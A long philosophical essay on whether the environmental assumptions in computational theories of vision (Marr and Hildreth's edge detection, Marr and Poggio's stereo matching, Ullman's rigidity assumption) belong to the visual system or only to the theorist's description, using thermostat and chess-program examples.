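# Environmental Assumptions in Computational Explanation: Does the System Make Them, or the Theorist?

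## What does it mean to say that a system "assumes" something about its environment?

A computational explanation accounts for an ability, such as seeing how far away a table is, by describing a calculation that a brain or a machine carries out. Vision scientists have produced many such explanations since the late 1970s, and people who study artificial neural networks now offer similar ones. They often write that the system "assumes" that objects are rigid or that surfaces are mostly smooth, and that its internal states "represent" edges, distances or objects. In ordinary life, assuming and representing go together, since a person who assumes something takes it to be true. It is much less clear that a layer of cells in the retina takes anything to be true. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such assumptions belong to the mechanism, to the environment, or to the person who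 describes both.

### Why vision seems to need assumptions

An eye works roughly like a pinhole camera. Light from a point in the scene travels in a straight line through the pupil to the retina, and where it lands depends on the point's direction but not on its distance. If the point lies a distance X to the side and Z ahead, and f is the depth of the eye, its image falls at x = fX/Z. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged. A coin two centimetres wide at one metre therefore makes the same image as a disc four centimetres wide at two metres, or any other disc with the same ratio of width to distance.

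Shape is as uncertain as size. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, note that a circular image could come from a ball, a flat disc facing the viewer, or an ellipse at just the right tilt. They argue that a perceiver needs prior assumptions to settle on one of these, and that the assumptions favour the ball because balls are likely objects and look much the same from many viewpoints, whereas the ellipse projects a circle only at a special angle. *The case against probabilistic inference* points out that the ambiguity runs in both directions, since infinitely many three-dimensional arrangements could produce one retinal image, and a single arrangement can produce infinitely many images. The first of these ambiguities is usually called underdetermination, meaning that the image limits what the scene could be without settling what it is.

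Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, rejects the argument, found in most textbooks, that the image is so ambiguous that the visual system must bring some knowledge of its own to it. If that were so, Warren argues, an animal would need knowledge of the world before it could see anything, and it is hard to say where the animal would have got it. Warren follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that for every property an animal can perceive, some pattern in the stimulation, perhaps a very complicated one, specifies it. But Warren grants that these patterns are reliable only within the animal's normal habitat. For instance, the height at which the horizon cuts across an object carries information about the object's size because gravity keeps things on the ground.

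So both camps need facts about the environment, but they differ over where to put them. The textbook view treats these facts as prior knowledge inside the perceiver, while Warren would leave them "in the environment where they belong".

### Vehicles, contents and levels

To state that disagreement exactly, we need the distinction psychologists draw between distal and proximal stimuli. *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2021) defines distal things as those out in the environment and proximal things as those that touch the sensory system. In vision, reflected light links the two. For example, the edge of a table is distal, and the change in brightness it causes across the retinal image is proximal.

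In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is a physical state or structure with causes and effects. The content is what that state represents, and it allows the state to be assessed as accurate or inaccurate. For example, a burst of firing in some nerve cells is not accurate or inaccurate in itself, but if it represents an edge, it is inaccurate when only a shadow is there.

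Egan shows how the two fit together with a device that adds. Whenever the device goes into one physical state and then a second, this causes it to go into a third. It computes addition if there is a mapping from its states to numbers under which the third state's number is always the sum of the other two. For example, a circuit might receive two voltages and output their sum. If we map n volts to the number n, inputs of two and three volts and an output of five volts map to 2 + 3 = 5. The voltages are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents.

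The circuit does not fix the mapping, however. If we instead map v volts to 2^v, the same run reads as 4 × 8 = 32, and the unchanged circuit counts as a multiplier rather than an adder. A slide rule multiplies on the same principle. Mappings are easy to come by, as Egan remarks. Much of the philosophy of representation concerns what more, if anything, a state needs before it really represents one thing rather than another.

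When the adder is part of a cash register, its numbers stand for prices, and the bill can be wrong for two reasons. The circuit may jam and give a false total, or the cashier may key in the wrong price, so that the bill is wrong even though the circuit adds correctly.

The vision scientist David Marr (1982) used the cash register to introduce the three levels at which he thought any information-processing machine has to be understood. The top level, the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of how people think prices should combine. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them all at once, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr points out that these conditions define addition, so the practice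 of shopping determines which function the register should compute.

At the second level the theorist chooses a representation for the input and output, and an algorithm that gets from one to the other. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice matters because adding is easy in the first two and awkward in the third. With Arabic numerals the algorithm may be the one children learn, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The third level is the hardware, which may differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil and a register adds with wires.

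Claims about the environment belong to the "why" part of Marr's computational level. The task of vision is to derive properties of the world from images, and Marr thought the theorist's main job was to find constraints that are strong enough to define a process and generally true of the world. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, insist that these constraints are facts about the physical environment, not the contents of anyone's representations. Yet they also quote Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and colleague, who wrote of "implicit assumptions utilized by the visual system" and explained that the computation incorporates them. An assumption that a visual system utilizes sounds different from a fact about the environment, but Ullman's wording leaves open which he meant.

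### Four readings of one sentence

Ullman's best-known assumption is that moving objects are rigid. The sentence "the system assumes that objects are rigid" can mean at least four things, and a household thermostat illustrates all of them more simply than an eye does. The thermostat responds to the air at the wall where it hangs, but it is meant to keep the whole room at 20 degrees. Suppose someone says that it assumes a fixed relation between the temperatures of the wall air and the room.

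In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools until it closes a switch and starts the boiler. This keeps the room at 20 degrees only if the air at the thermostat is as warm as the air elsewhere in the room. If the thermostat hangs in a cold draught by the window, the boiler will run until the room is stifling. No part of the device corresponds to this match in temperature, and the same strip and switch could control a greenhouse. The match is a *condition of success*, a fact about the environment that must hold for the output to be right, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it.

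Now suppose the manufacturer learns that the walls of most houses are one degree colder than the middle of the room, and shifts the dial so that the switch opens at 19 degrees when the pointer is at 20. This shift is a *built-in assumption*. It is an identifiable feature of the thermostat's structure, and it makes the thermostat work better because it fits a fact about houses. Undoing it would make the room overheat by a degree. But no state of the device represents the difference between wall and room temperature, because the shift only makes the switch open early.

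A digital thermostat can deal with the same difference by storing it as a number in memory. The control program reads the temperature at the wall, adds the stored 1.0, and compares the result with the setting. A second program uses the same number to work out when to start the boiler so that the house is warm by seven, and a third uses it to display the room temperature on a screen. An installer who finds that the true difference in this house is two degrees can correct the entry. It seems fair to say that a state of the device represents the difference, because several processes use it as the value of that difference and because the stored value can be wrong. We can call this a *represented assumption*.

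People also attribute assumptions to a system in ordinary talk, as when the owner of the thermostat in the draught says that it "thinks the whole room is cold". The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. The owner's remark is useful, since the family can learn from it why the boiler is running and that somebody should move the thermostat. But it would be equally useful with any of the three devices on the wall, so the family can't use it to work out which one they have. On this last reading, the assumption is a description that the theorist adds. Egan, in *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, takes a related view of what scientists say about the content of mental states, and calls such talk a gloss.

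More than one of these readings can apply to the same system. The number in memory has to be roughly true for the room to be comfortable, so a represented assumption is normally also a condition of success, and people can talk loosely about any system. But authors use the same words for different readings. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, allows that assumptions about the environment are "built into the mechanism", but only in the sense that the mechanism will succeed if they are true. This is the condition-of-success reading, which applies even to the plain thermostat. Warren writes of neural networks that only have to be tuned to the patterns that gravity and surface texture produce, which is closer to the shifted dial. Yuille and Kersten credit early vision scientists such as Helmholtz with the idea that perception draws on knowledge stored in memory,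 which is closer to the digital model.

### What turns on the choice

The readings differ first in what a theorist should expect to find inside the system. A represented assumption requires a vehicle, a state that carries the content and that other processes can use. A built-in assumption requires only a feature, perhaps of the wiring or the connection strengths, whose alteration would impair performance in a predictable way. A condition of success implies nothing about the inside of the system, and a theorist checks it by measuring the environment, such as houses or habitats. So a proof that vision can succeed only where objects are rigid would not by itself reveal anything about the brain. A theorist can easily move from such a proof to a claim about the brain without noticing, because the verb "assumes" is used for both.

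They also differ in what counts as an error. If the digital thermostat, with its stored 1.0, is in a house where the walls are two degrees colder than the room, the room ends up a degree too warm and the stored number is false. With the shifted dial, the room's temperature is also wrong, but the dial is poorly suited to the house, not false. Egan treats errors in vision similarly. In poor light a person may mistake a shadow for the edge of an object, even though the mechanism in early vision computes the same mathematical function as ever. This is an error only relative to the task of seeing what is where, and attributing content to the mechanism's states lets us classify its runs as accurate or mistaken.

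An error can show that a system depends on a condition without showing that the system represents that condition, as in a case that Warren describes. The fish *Gnathonemus petersii* surrounds itself with a weak electric field and senses how nearby objects distort it. Each object casts an electric shadow on the fish's skin. The steepness of the shadow's edge, divided by its peak strength, varies with the object's distance but stays the same for most sizes, shapes and materials. Perfect metal spheres are an exception, since a sphere three centimetres away produces the same ratio as a cube at four and a half. When researchers trained fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, the fish misjudged the distance of the spheres by a centimetre and a half, as predicted. The fish's success depends on the absence of such spheres, which are rare where it lives. The experiment is good evidence that the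 fish relies on the ratio, but it gives no reason to look for a state in the fish that represents anything about spheres, including an assumption that there are none.

The third difference appears when the environment changes. If we move the thermostats to a house whose walls are as warm as its rooms, the plain one works perfectly. The one with the shifted dial leaves the room a degree too cold until someone turns the screw. The digital one also leaves the room a degree too cold, shows the wrong temperature on its screen, and starts the boiler too late in the morning. All three errors come from one false number, so correcting that number fixes them all.

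This is a useful but not a sure sign of a represented assumption. A manufacturer can lock the number so that nobody can revise it, and a structure can change through learning or evolution without any state that represents what it is adapting to. Showing that a system would fail in a different world doesn't help much either. Egan observes that a perceptual mechanism could exist where its assumptions were radically false, although neither it nor the animals that had it would be likely to last long. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky surfaces, where the function that human brains are thought to compute to match the two eyes' images would no longer pair the right points. An unchanged mechanism would fail there whether the assumption of smoothness was represented, built in or only a condition of success. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at how the mechanism fails and what else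 goes wrong at the same time.

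## How does an assumption about the world do its work in a theory of vision?

In the late 1970s, Marr and several colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed three theories that philosophers still use as test cases. They explain how a visual system could find edges, match the images in the two eyes, and recover the shape of a moving object. All three are precise enough to calculate with, so we can follow each calculation and look for the point where a claim about the world enters.

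### Finding edges

An image can be written as a grid of brightness values. Edges in the scene usually produce changes in these values, but the changes vary in size, from the grain of a wooden table to the soft border of its shadow. In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), Marr and Hildreth therefore blur the image by several different amounts and look for changes in each blurred copy separately.

Here is a row of ten values that passes from a dark region to a light one:

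10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20, 20

The brightness rises most steeply between 12 and 18. To find that place automatically, take each value except the two at the ends, add its two neighbours, and subtract twice the value itself:

0, 0, 2, 4, −4, −2, 0, 0

These second differences measure how the slope is changing. They are positive while the slope gets steeper and negative while it flattens. They pass through zero between the 4 and the −4, where the rise is steepest. Marr and Hildreth call such a place a zero-crossing.

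In a two-dimensional image, the Laplacian, written ∇², does the job of the second difference by adding the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. For the blurring, Marr and Hildreth use a Gaussian, G, a bell-shaped set of weights under which nearby points count most. The two operations combine into a single filter:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the filter and σ sets the amount of blur. To apply the filter at a point, one multiplies each brightness value around the point by the corresponding filter value and adds up the results. The filter's values are negative in the centre and positive in the ring around it, and they sum to zero, so a patch of uniform brightness gives zero.

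The formula has no terms for surfaces or light, which Egan later uses in her argument about content. But a fact about the environment guided the choice of formula. Marr and Hildreth observe that the things that change the brightness of an image, such as creases, scratches and shadows, have definite locations, unlike ripples that spread across a scene and add together. A filter should therefore average only over nearby points. It should also respond to only a limited range of scales. These two demands conflict, and the Gaussian is the best compromise between them. When Marr and Hildreth tried a filter with a sharply limited range of scales, strong edges produced echoes, extra zero-crossings that corresponded to nothing in the scene. A filter that cut off abruptly in space found too few zero-crossings. In a world of ripples, the Gaussian filter would still compute the same function, but there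 would be little reason to compute it.

So far we have found only changes in brightness. "We have no right to call these edges," Marr writes, because an edge is partly a physical thing. Each blurred copy of the image also has its own map of zero-crossings. These maps often agree, although no mathematical law requires them to. For example, we can imitate a coarser filter on the row above by using the values two places away instead of the immediate neighbours. We get 2, 8, 6, −6, −8, −2, which changes sign between the same two values as before.

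The *spatial coincidence assumption* is the theory's basis for inferring facts about the scene from brightness. The assumption is that if a zero-crossing has the same position and orientation in several filters of neighbouring sizes, a single physical phenomenon caused it, whether a change in depth, surface slant, reflectance or lighting. Applying the assumption requires at least two filters.

The assumption appears in the program as a rule for combining maps. Where zero-crossings coincide, the program records one edge segment, with a position, an orientation and a contrast. The theorist expects this rule to produce a good description of the scene on the grounds that coinciding changes have one cause, but the program does not store that claim.

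The combining rule allows for some of the exceptions. The two sides of a thin bar show up separately in a fine filter and blur together in a coarse one, so the program ignores the coarse one there. A shadow that falls across the boundary between two paints usually shifts the coarse zero-crossing to one side. But if the shadow lies exactly along the boundary, the fine and coarse zero-crossings coincide, and the program records one edge where there are two physical causes. Marr and Hildreth expect this to be rare. Even when it happens, every step of the program runs as it should. The program's success therefore depends on the rarity of such shadows as well as on the combining rule it contains.

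Marr also proposes that some retinal cells carry the filter's positive values and others its negative values. A later cell that fired only when two neighbouring retinal cells of opposite kinds were both active would then detect a zero-crossing. The recorded responses of such retinal cells to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar look much as the formula predicts. Experiments on how well people detect faint patterns had also suggested filters of four sizes at each point of the visual field, with centres about 3 to 21 minutes of arc wide. These results are evidence for the filters, but they don't bear on the rule for combining them, which is the part of the theory that relies on the assumption about causes.

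### Matching the images in the two eyes

The two eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so a nearby object appears at different positions in the two images. This difference, called disparity, indicates depth, but only if the visual system pairs the right points. The psychologist Bela Julesz showed how hard the pairing can be with his random-dot stereograms. These are pairs of pictures filled with random dots, identical except that one region is shifted sideways. A person who views one picture with each eye sees the region float in front of the background or sink behind it. Neither picture alone contains a recognisable object, so the visual system cannot use object recognition to pair the points. Even four dots in each image allow 16 possible pairs, of which four are correct.

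Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, start from two facts about physical surfaces. A given point on a surface has only one position at a time, and surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Marr and Poggio use the first fact to justify a *uniqueness* rule, which assigns each item in an image at most one disparity. They use the second to justify a *continuity* rule, which says that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. The exceptions are at the boundaries of objects, where depth jumps, and these boundaries take up a small part of most images.

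The algorithm is a network with one cell for every combination of position and disparity. A cell that is on marks a possible match. At the start, every cell is on where a dot in one image could pair with a dot in the other, false matches included. All the cells then update together, again and again, by this rule:

Cₙ₊₁(x, y, d) = T[ Σ_S Cₙ − ε Σ_O Cₙ + C₀(x, y, d) ]

C is 1 if a cell is on and 0 if it is off. The cell's position is given by x and y, its disparity by d, and the step by n. Σ_S counts the nearby active cells with the same disparity. Σ_O counts the active rivals, the cells that would pair one of the same two dots with something else. The number ε sets how heavily rivals count, and C₀ is the cell's starting state. T turns the cell on if the total in the brackets reaches a threshold and off otherwise.

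A network of nine cells is small enough to run by hand. Let the left eye see three adjacent dots, L1, L2 and L3, and the right eye three more, R1, R2 and R3. All nine possible pairs start on. The cells L1–R1, L2–R2 and L3–R3 have the same disparity, so they excite one another. L1–R2 and L1–R3 are rivals of L1–R1, because they use the same left dot, and L2–R1 and L3–R1 are rivals because they use the same right dot. To keep the sums simple, let ε be ¼ and the threshold 1½. (Marr and Poggio's own simulation used 2 and 3, with excitation over a disc five cells across.)

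L1–R1 has two active neighbours at its own disparity and four active rivals. Its total is 2 − (¼ × 4) + 1 = 2. L1–R2 has only one such neighbour, L2–R3, and also has four rivals, so its total is 1. L1–R3 has no neighbour at its disparity and gets 0. The full set of totals is:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **L2** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **L3** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only the cells on the diagonal reach the threshold. At the second step, each has two active neighbours and no active rivals, so its total is 3. L1–R2 now has no active neighbours and two active rivals, so it gets ½ and stays off. The network has settled on three dots side by side at one depth.

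If we remove the excitatory connections, all nine cells get a total of 0 and switch off. If we remove only the inhibitory ones, L1–R2 and the three cells like it get 2 and stay on, so L2 ends up at three depths at once. The assumption that depth varies smoothly therefore has its effect through the excitatory connections, and the assumption that each point has one depth has its effect through the inhibitory ones.

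Marr also explains why support from neighbours tends to favour the true matches. If dots fill a tenth of the positions in each image, a tenth of the cells at the correct disparity start on, because every dot lines up with its partner. At a wrong disparity dots line up only by chance, so about a hundredth of the cells start on. Marr and Poggio's network reached a stable and correct answer after 14 steps on a stereogram with half its positions filled. It also solved stereograms with fewer than a tenth filled, though more slowly. In one test they matched the dots at the borders of a square but left its centre uncorrelated. The centre never became stable in the network, and people who look at the same stereogram see the centre shimmer.

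The network goes wrong in a world where the rules are false. The three dots in the example could lie one behind another, so that L1 belongs with R3, L2 with R2 and L3 with R1. This arrangement satisfies uniqueness but not continuity. It produces the same two images, so the network again outputs a row of dots at one depth. An active cell such as L1–R1 then marks a false match, but no cell falsely represents surfaces as smooth, because no cell has that content.

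The layout of the connections matters as well as their presence. Marr criticises Dev's 1975 algorithm, in which inhibition runs along lines pointing straight out from the viewer. This wiring allows only one surface in any direction, but a person looking into a shallow lake sees both the water's surface and the bottom. Marr and Poggio's inhibition runs along the separate lines of sight of the two eyes. This allows for both surfaces, because it requires only that each visible mark lie on one or the other. The difference in wiring corresponds to two different claims about the world, as one would expect if the assumption were built into the network.

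Marr and Poggio's wording leaves some room for confusion. They say they derive the algorithm by constructing "an explicit representation of the two rules", but this representation is a diagram of the lines of sight and the lines of equal disparity. The rules are explicit to a reader of that diagram. They write that in the running network, the global order can remain "implicit in the network's structure".

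Human vision may not enforce uniqueness even this far. Marr notes that people readily accept some double matches, in which one mark in one eye pairs with two in the other. He suggests that the world satisfies uniqueness so reliably that the visual system can assume it "without internally checking it". "Assume" means something weaker here than it would for the 1976 network, which has uniqueness wired in. If nothing in human vision blocks double matches, then uniqueness is only a condition for human vision to succeed. The same fact about surfaces can therefore play different roles in two explanations of the same ability. Marr and Poggio left open whether the brain uses an algorithm like theirs.

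### Recovering shape from motion

Ullman's theory concerns what a viewer can learn from movement alone. In one of his demonstrations, a film shows dots on two transparent cylinders, one inside the other, turning in opposite directions. Each frame looks like a random scatter of dots, but when the film runs, people see the two cylinders. Countless other movements of the dots, such as the swirling of a snowstorm, could have produced the same frames.

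The following example shows how rigidity narrows the choice. Imagine parallel rays that carry each point straight onto a screen, so that the image keeps horizontal and vertical positions and loses depth. This is orthographic projection, a good approximation for small or distant objects. A rod's image is 3 centimetres long in one view and 4 in the next. If the rod can stretch, this tells us nothing about depth. If it is rigid, its length is the same both times, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

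3² + z₁² = 4² + z₂²

where z₁ and z₂ are the differences in depth between its ends. A rod 5 centimetres long would fit, with its ends first 4 and then 3 centimetres apart in depth. Rods of many other lengths would fit too, so the calculation needs more points and more views. But the assumption has already appeared, as the equals sign between the two views.

According to Ullman's structure-from-motion theorem, three orthographic views of four points that do not all lie in one plane are enough to determine the shape of a rigid arrangement, up to a reflection in depth. The theorem assumes that the viewer already knows which point in one view matches which point in the next.

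A count of measurements and unknowns makes the result plausible. Put one of the four points at the origin in every view, which removes any movement of the whole. The first view gives the horizontal and vertical positions of the other three points and leaves their three depths unknown. Each later view adds an unknown rotation, which takes three numbers to describe, two for the axis and one for the angle. This makes 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 unknowns. Each later view also supplies two coordinates for each of three points, so the two together supply 12 measurements. (Marr's version of the count is 18 against 15, because he includes the six coordinates from the first view on both sides.)

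Counting measurements and unknowns doesn't prove the theorem. Two views give six measurements for six unknowns, yet they generally leave a family of rigid shapes possible, because the equations are not independent. Marr says the hard part of the proof is showing that the relations from three views are independent. The reflection ambiguity cannot be removed, because reversing an object in depth and rotating it in the opposite direction leaves every orthographic image unchanged.

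Points that are not moving rigidly will almost never pass as rigid, because three of the 12 measurements are spare. The other nine are enough to narrow the shape and the rotations to at most a few possibilities. If the points are moving rigidly, the three spare measurements must then take particular values. Points that drift independently would match all three only by chance. If each measurement could take any of a hundred distinguishable values, the odds would be roughly one in a million.

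These odds are the basis for what Ullman called the *rigidity assumption*: if a changing pattern has a unique interpretation as a rigid body in motion, then such a body caused it, and the pattern should be interpreted that way. The first part is a claim about the world, and the second is an instruction to the interpreter. Neither part implies that all objects are rigid. *The Interpretation of Structure from Motion* (1976), an early report of Ullman's work, proposes to divide an image into groups of four elements, test each group for a rigid interpretation, and combine the results. When such a system is shown a flapping flag, most groups will fail the test, and the system will give no answer rather than a false one. The system checks whether four points are moving rigidly, but its answers depend on the assumption that a rigid fit is never an accident, which it doesn't check.

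Marr points out that a strict test also fails when the measurements are slightly inaccurate or the object is slightly flexible. A usable system therefore has to accept near fits, which makes it more likely to mistake a nonrigid object for a rigid one. For example, a ten-centimetre cube that stretches and shrinks along the line of sight as it turns can produce images that match those of a rigid box half as deep to within about a millimetre. In *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*, Longuet-Higgins (1991) extended the theorem to views with perspective and found his method fairly tolerant of errors, except when the points lie almost in a plane or the views are very similar.

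### What people see

Ullman later gave up the all-or-nothing test. People can see the shape of rubbery objects in motion, and they need a longer look than three views would require. The scheme in *Maximizing Rigidity* (Ullman 1984) keeps a running model of the object's three-dimensional shape. For each new view, it chooses the depths that fit the view while changing the distances between the model's points as little as possible. The model improves from view to view if the object is rigid, and it can follow the object's changes if the object is flexible. An internal state now represents the object's current shape, but the preference for rigidity is still not represented. It lies in the updating rule, which keeps the changes in distance small.

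On either version, a person who watches a rigid object with clearly visible parts ought to see it as rigid. In the early 1950s, the American scientist Adelbert Ames described a famous counterexample, a flat trapezoid painted to look like a rectangular window seen at an angle. When it turns steadily about a vertical axis, people watching from a distance see it swing back and forth. The longer side always looks nearer, though for half of each turn it is farther away.

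The swinging window alone is not much of an objection to Ullman. During the misleading half-turn, viewers see roughly the reflected shape turning the other way, and his theorem allows for reflections. A stronger objection arises when someone fixes a rod through the window. Viewers then see the rod go all the way round while the window swings, so that the rod seems to bend or to pass through the frame. The rod and window form one rigid object with corners and ends that are easy to follow, yet people see two things moving in a way that no rigid object could.

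A likely reason is that each single view suggests a shape, which can override the evidence from motion. Sinha and Vaina (2014), in *Motion sequence analysis in the presence of figural cues*, tested this with wire-frame objects. They started with a cube and another simple solid and made five altered versions of each by randomly shifting the corners in depth, by up to 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the object's full depth. All six versions of each object are rigid and look alike from the starting viewpoint. On each trial, two versions rocked back and forth by ten degrees, side by side, and observers clicked on the one that looked less rigid. In another condition, observers saw only the corners, as dots.

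If people worked out shape from motion alone, the altered versions should look no less rigid than the originals. If the outline in each frame also matters, the altered versions should look less rigid the more their depths depart from the solid that the first view suggests, but only when the connecting lines are visible. Sinha and Vaina report that the results supported the second prediction. They tested only four people, two healthy adults and two stroke patients with damaged motion perception, one of whom could not see three-dimensional shape from motion at all. The small rotation also favoured the use of outlines, because successive views were very similar and, by Longuet-Higgins's analysis, similar views make a calculation from motion sensitive to error.

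A larger experiment, reported by Maruya and Zaidi (2023) in *Object Rigidity*, varied the speed of rotation. It used two rings set at an angle and rigidly joined at one point on their rims. As the pair turns about a vertical axis, many people see one ring wobble or roll on the other. Ten observers judged whether the rings were rigidly connected. The rings came in ten versions, including plain circles, circles with a gap or a painted patch at the joint, ellipses, octagons and squares. The joint moved at 0.6, 6 or 60 degrees of visual angle per second. Each observer made 2,400 judgements.

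For plain circular rings, reports of non-rigidity rose from about 25 per cent at the slowest speed to 60 per cent at the middle speed and 90 per cent at the fastest. Gaps and paint made the rings look more rigid, especially at the middle speed. Octagons looked more rigid still, and squares almost always looked rigid. One of the ten versions was a pair of circular rings that really wobbled against each other. Its images were identical to those of the rigid pair, and observers' reports of the two were nearly identical.

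A defender of Ullman could fairly reply to part of this that the theorem applies only after the viewer has matched points from one view to the next, and a smooth circle has no points to match. Corners, gaps and painted patches supply such points and make the rings look rigid, much as one would expect from the theory. High speed could disrupt the matching again. So the illusion of the circular rings may show only that the visual system lacks the input that Ullman's calculation needs.

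Maruya and Zaidi support this diagnosis with simulations. They modelled cells in early visual cortex that respond to local motion and found that, for the rings, these cells mostly signal movement at right angles to the contour, not along the direction of rotation. They then trained a small neural network to tell rotation from wobbling and gave it these signals. The network classified almost all of them as wobbling, for every shape, but it favoured rotation when the signals came from simulated mechanisms that track corners and other features. A combined model accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's reports. It relied on tracking at low speeds and local motion at high speeds, and included expectations about which shapes tend to roll or wobble.

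But the reply does not cover the wire-frames or the rod in the Ames window, where corners are in plain view and the motion is slow. Nor does it cover the surface described in *A Convexity-Bias Model Can Explain Non-Rigid Percepts of Rigidly Moving Structure-From-Motion Stimuli*, a conference abstract. One part of this surface bulges outward and another is hollow. When it turns rigidly, observers tend to see the hollow part as a second bulge, and because two bulges could not produce these images by turning together, they see the parts move relative to each other. Here a preference for bulging shapes outweighs the preference for rigidity. *Anisotropy of object non-rigidity*, a 2024 preprint, reports that turning the display by 90 degrees changes how rigid the same object looks, although it would not change the result of the test that Ullman described.

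People also perceive shape well when the rigidity assumption doesn't help. In *Discerning nonrigid 3D shapes from motion cues*, Jain and Zaidi (2011) asked observers to distinguish the cross-sections of turning cylinders from their motion, and the observers did as well with flexing cylinders as with rigid ones. But observers also make characteristic mistakes. In *Perceptual Biases in the Interpretation of Non-Rigid Shape Transformations from Motion*, Choi, Feldman and Singh (2024) found that when the smaller part of a two-part object changed length, observers often saw a different non-rigid change. The researchers conclude that the rigidity assumption is too restrictive, especially in a world full of animals.

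These results count heavily against the rigidity assumption as Ullman stated it, because people do not see a rigid object whenever the images permit one. The results are compatible with a weaker preference for rigidity that other preferences can outweigh, as in the rod-and-window case, or with no general preference at all. Maruya and Zaidi drew their classifier's 6,300 training examples at random from a set with equal numbers of rotations and wobbles, so its training gave it almost no bias toward rigid motion. The model still reproduced the conditions under which people see the rings as rigid. The model covers only one family of shapes, and its adjustable balance between two mechanisms gives it some freedom to fit the data. But it shows that a system can usually see rigid things as rigid on the basis of its motion signals, without any rule favouring rigidity.

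## What would show that the assumption belongs to the system?

The weakest standard is the one Egan gave in 1992, that an assumption is "built into" a mechanism if the mechanism succeeds when the assumption is true. We can apply this standard without looking inside the mechanism, as long as we know which function the mechanism computes and in which worlds computing it gives right answers.

The standard counts far too many conditions as the system's assumptions. Ullman's mechanism for recovering shape from motion needs rigid objects, but it also gives right answers only if light travels in straight lines, the air is clear and the blood reaching the eye carries oxygen. We can also add irrelevant conditions without limit. If a mechanism succeeds wherever objects are rigid, it also succeeds wherever objects are rigid and copper conducts electricity, but nobody would say that the visual system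 makes an assumption about copper.

One repair is to count only the conditions that help determine what the scene is. Vision scientists assume rigidity because the images alone don't determine the shape, and Egan likewise introduces such assumptions as information that the input lacks. This repair removes oxygen and copper from the list. It keeps the condition that light travels in straight lines, since each image would fit many more scenes if light could curve. But the repair also sorts conditions by their role in the theorist's derivation, so any two mechanisms that compute the same function would get the same list, however different they were inside.

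Egan can accept all this. She wanted to show that the same mechanism could exist in a world where the assumption is false, and the weak reading of "built in" is enough for that. But deciding whether an assumption belongs to the system requires a standard by which one system could make the assumption and another with the same inputs and outputs could not.

### The queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to an opponent, who can expect to chase the queen around the board, but Dennett reported that nothing in the rival program had that content. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked what in the machine could make such a remark appropriate. He calls information inexplicit when a system has it without any symbol with that content, and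 he describes several ways this could happen.

A chess program might contain an instruction to move the queen whenever it is early in the game. The machine would execute this instruction without representing it. It represents the positions of the pieces and can use them as premises in working out a move, but the instruction is not among its premises. Cummins compares the machine to a rubber band, which represents no rule about stretching but stretches when someone pulls it. A copy of the program may be stored on a disk, but only the software that runs the program reads that copy.

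The early queen could also result from the order of the program's steps. Suppose the program considers the least valuable pieces first and moves on to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If its designer set the standard for an acceptable move with the middle of the game in mind, few opening moves will be aggressive enough, and the program will reach the queen too soon. Cummins gives a simpler example, a fault-finding program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although its memory contains no entry recording this.

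The cause may instead lie mostly with the opponents. The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good players might defeat them in a way that leaves the queen as the only defence for the knights. The program need not contain anything about the queen. Cummins compares this to directions to a house that consist of turns and parked cars. They work only while the neighbours park in their usual places, and the only way to work out from them where the house is would be to follow them, on the ground or on a map.

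The neighbours' parking habits are a condition of success for the directions. The instruction and the order of steps are closer to built-in assumptions, because a programmer could find and change them. To stop the program from bringing its queen out early, the programmer would delete a line in one case, reset the standard for acceptable moves in another, and write better opening tactics in the third. The remark about what the program "thinks" would be equally apt in all three cases, so, like the owner's remark about the thermostat in the draught, it doesn't show what the program contains. Evolution gives another reason for caution. Egan quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's "007 principle", that evolved creatures generally will not use resources to store or process information when they can use the structure of the environment instead.

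Cummins sets a higher standard for knowledge and belief. The system must contain a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against. In his example, a novice at appliance repair believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that the plug is worth checking. An expert system may instead have the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in", which is faster to use and leads to different mistakes. Cummins insists that the belief and the rule differ in content as well as format, because the belief is about appliances and the rule is about what to do. The belief can also be used for other purposes. Someone who wants to be sure that a saw won't start while they clean it can infer from the belief, but not from the rule, that they should unplug it.

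### Why a system cannot represent every rule it follows

If a system has an assumption only when it stores the assumption as a statement and consults it, a regress follows, at least for rules of inference. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept also that if these two premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees, but then asks for a fourth statement linking all three premises to the conclusion. However many statements Achilles adds, the tortoise never has to draw the conclusion.

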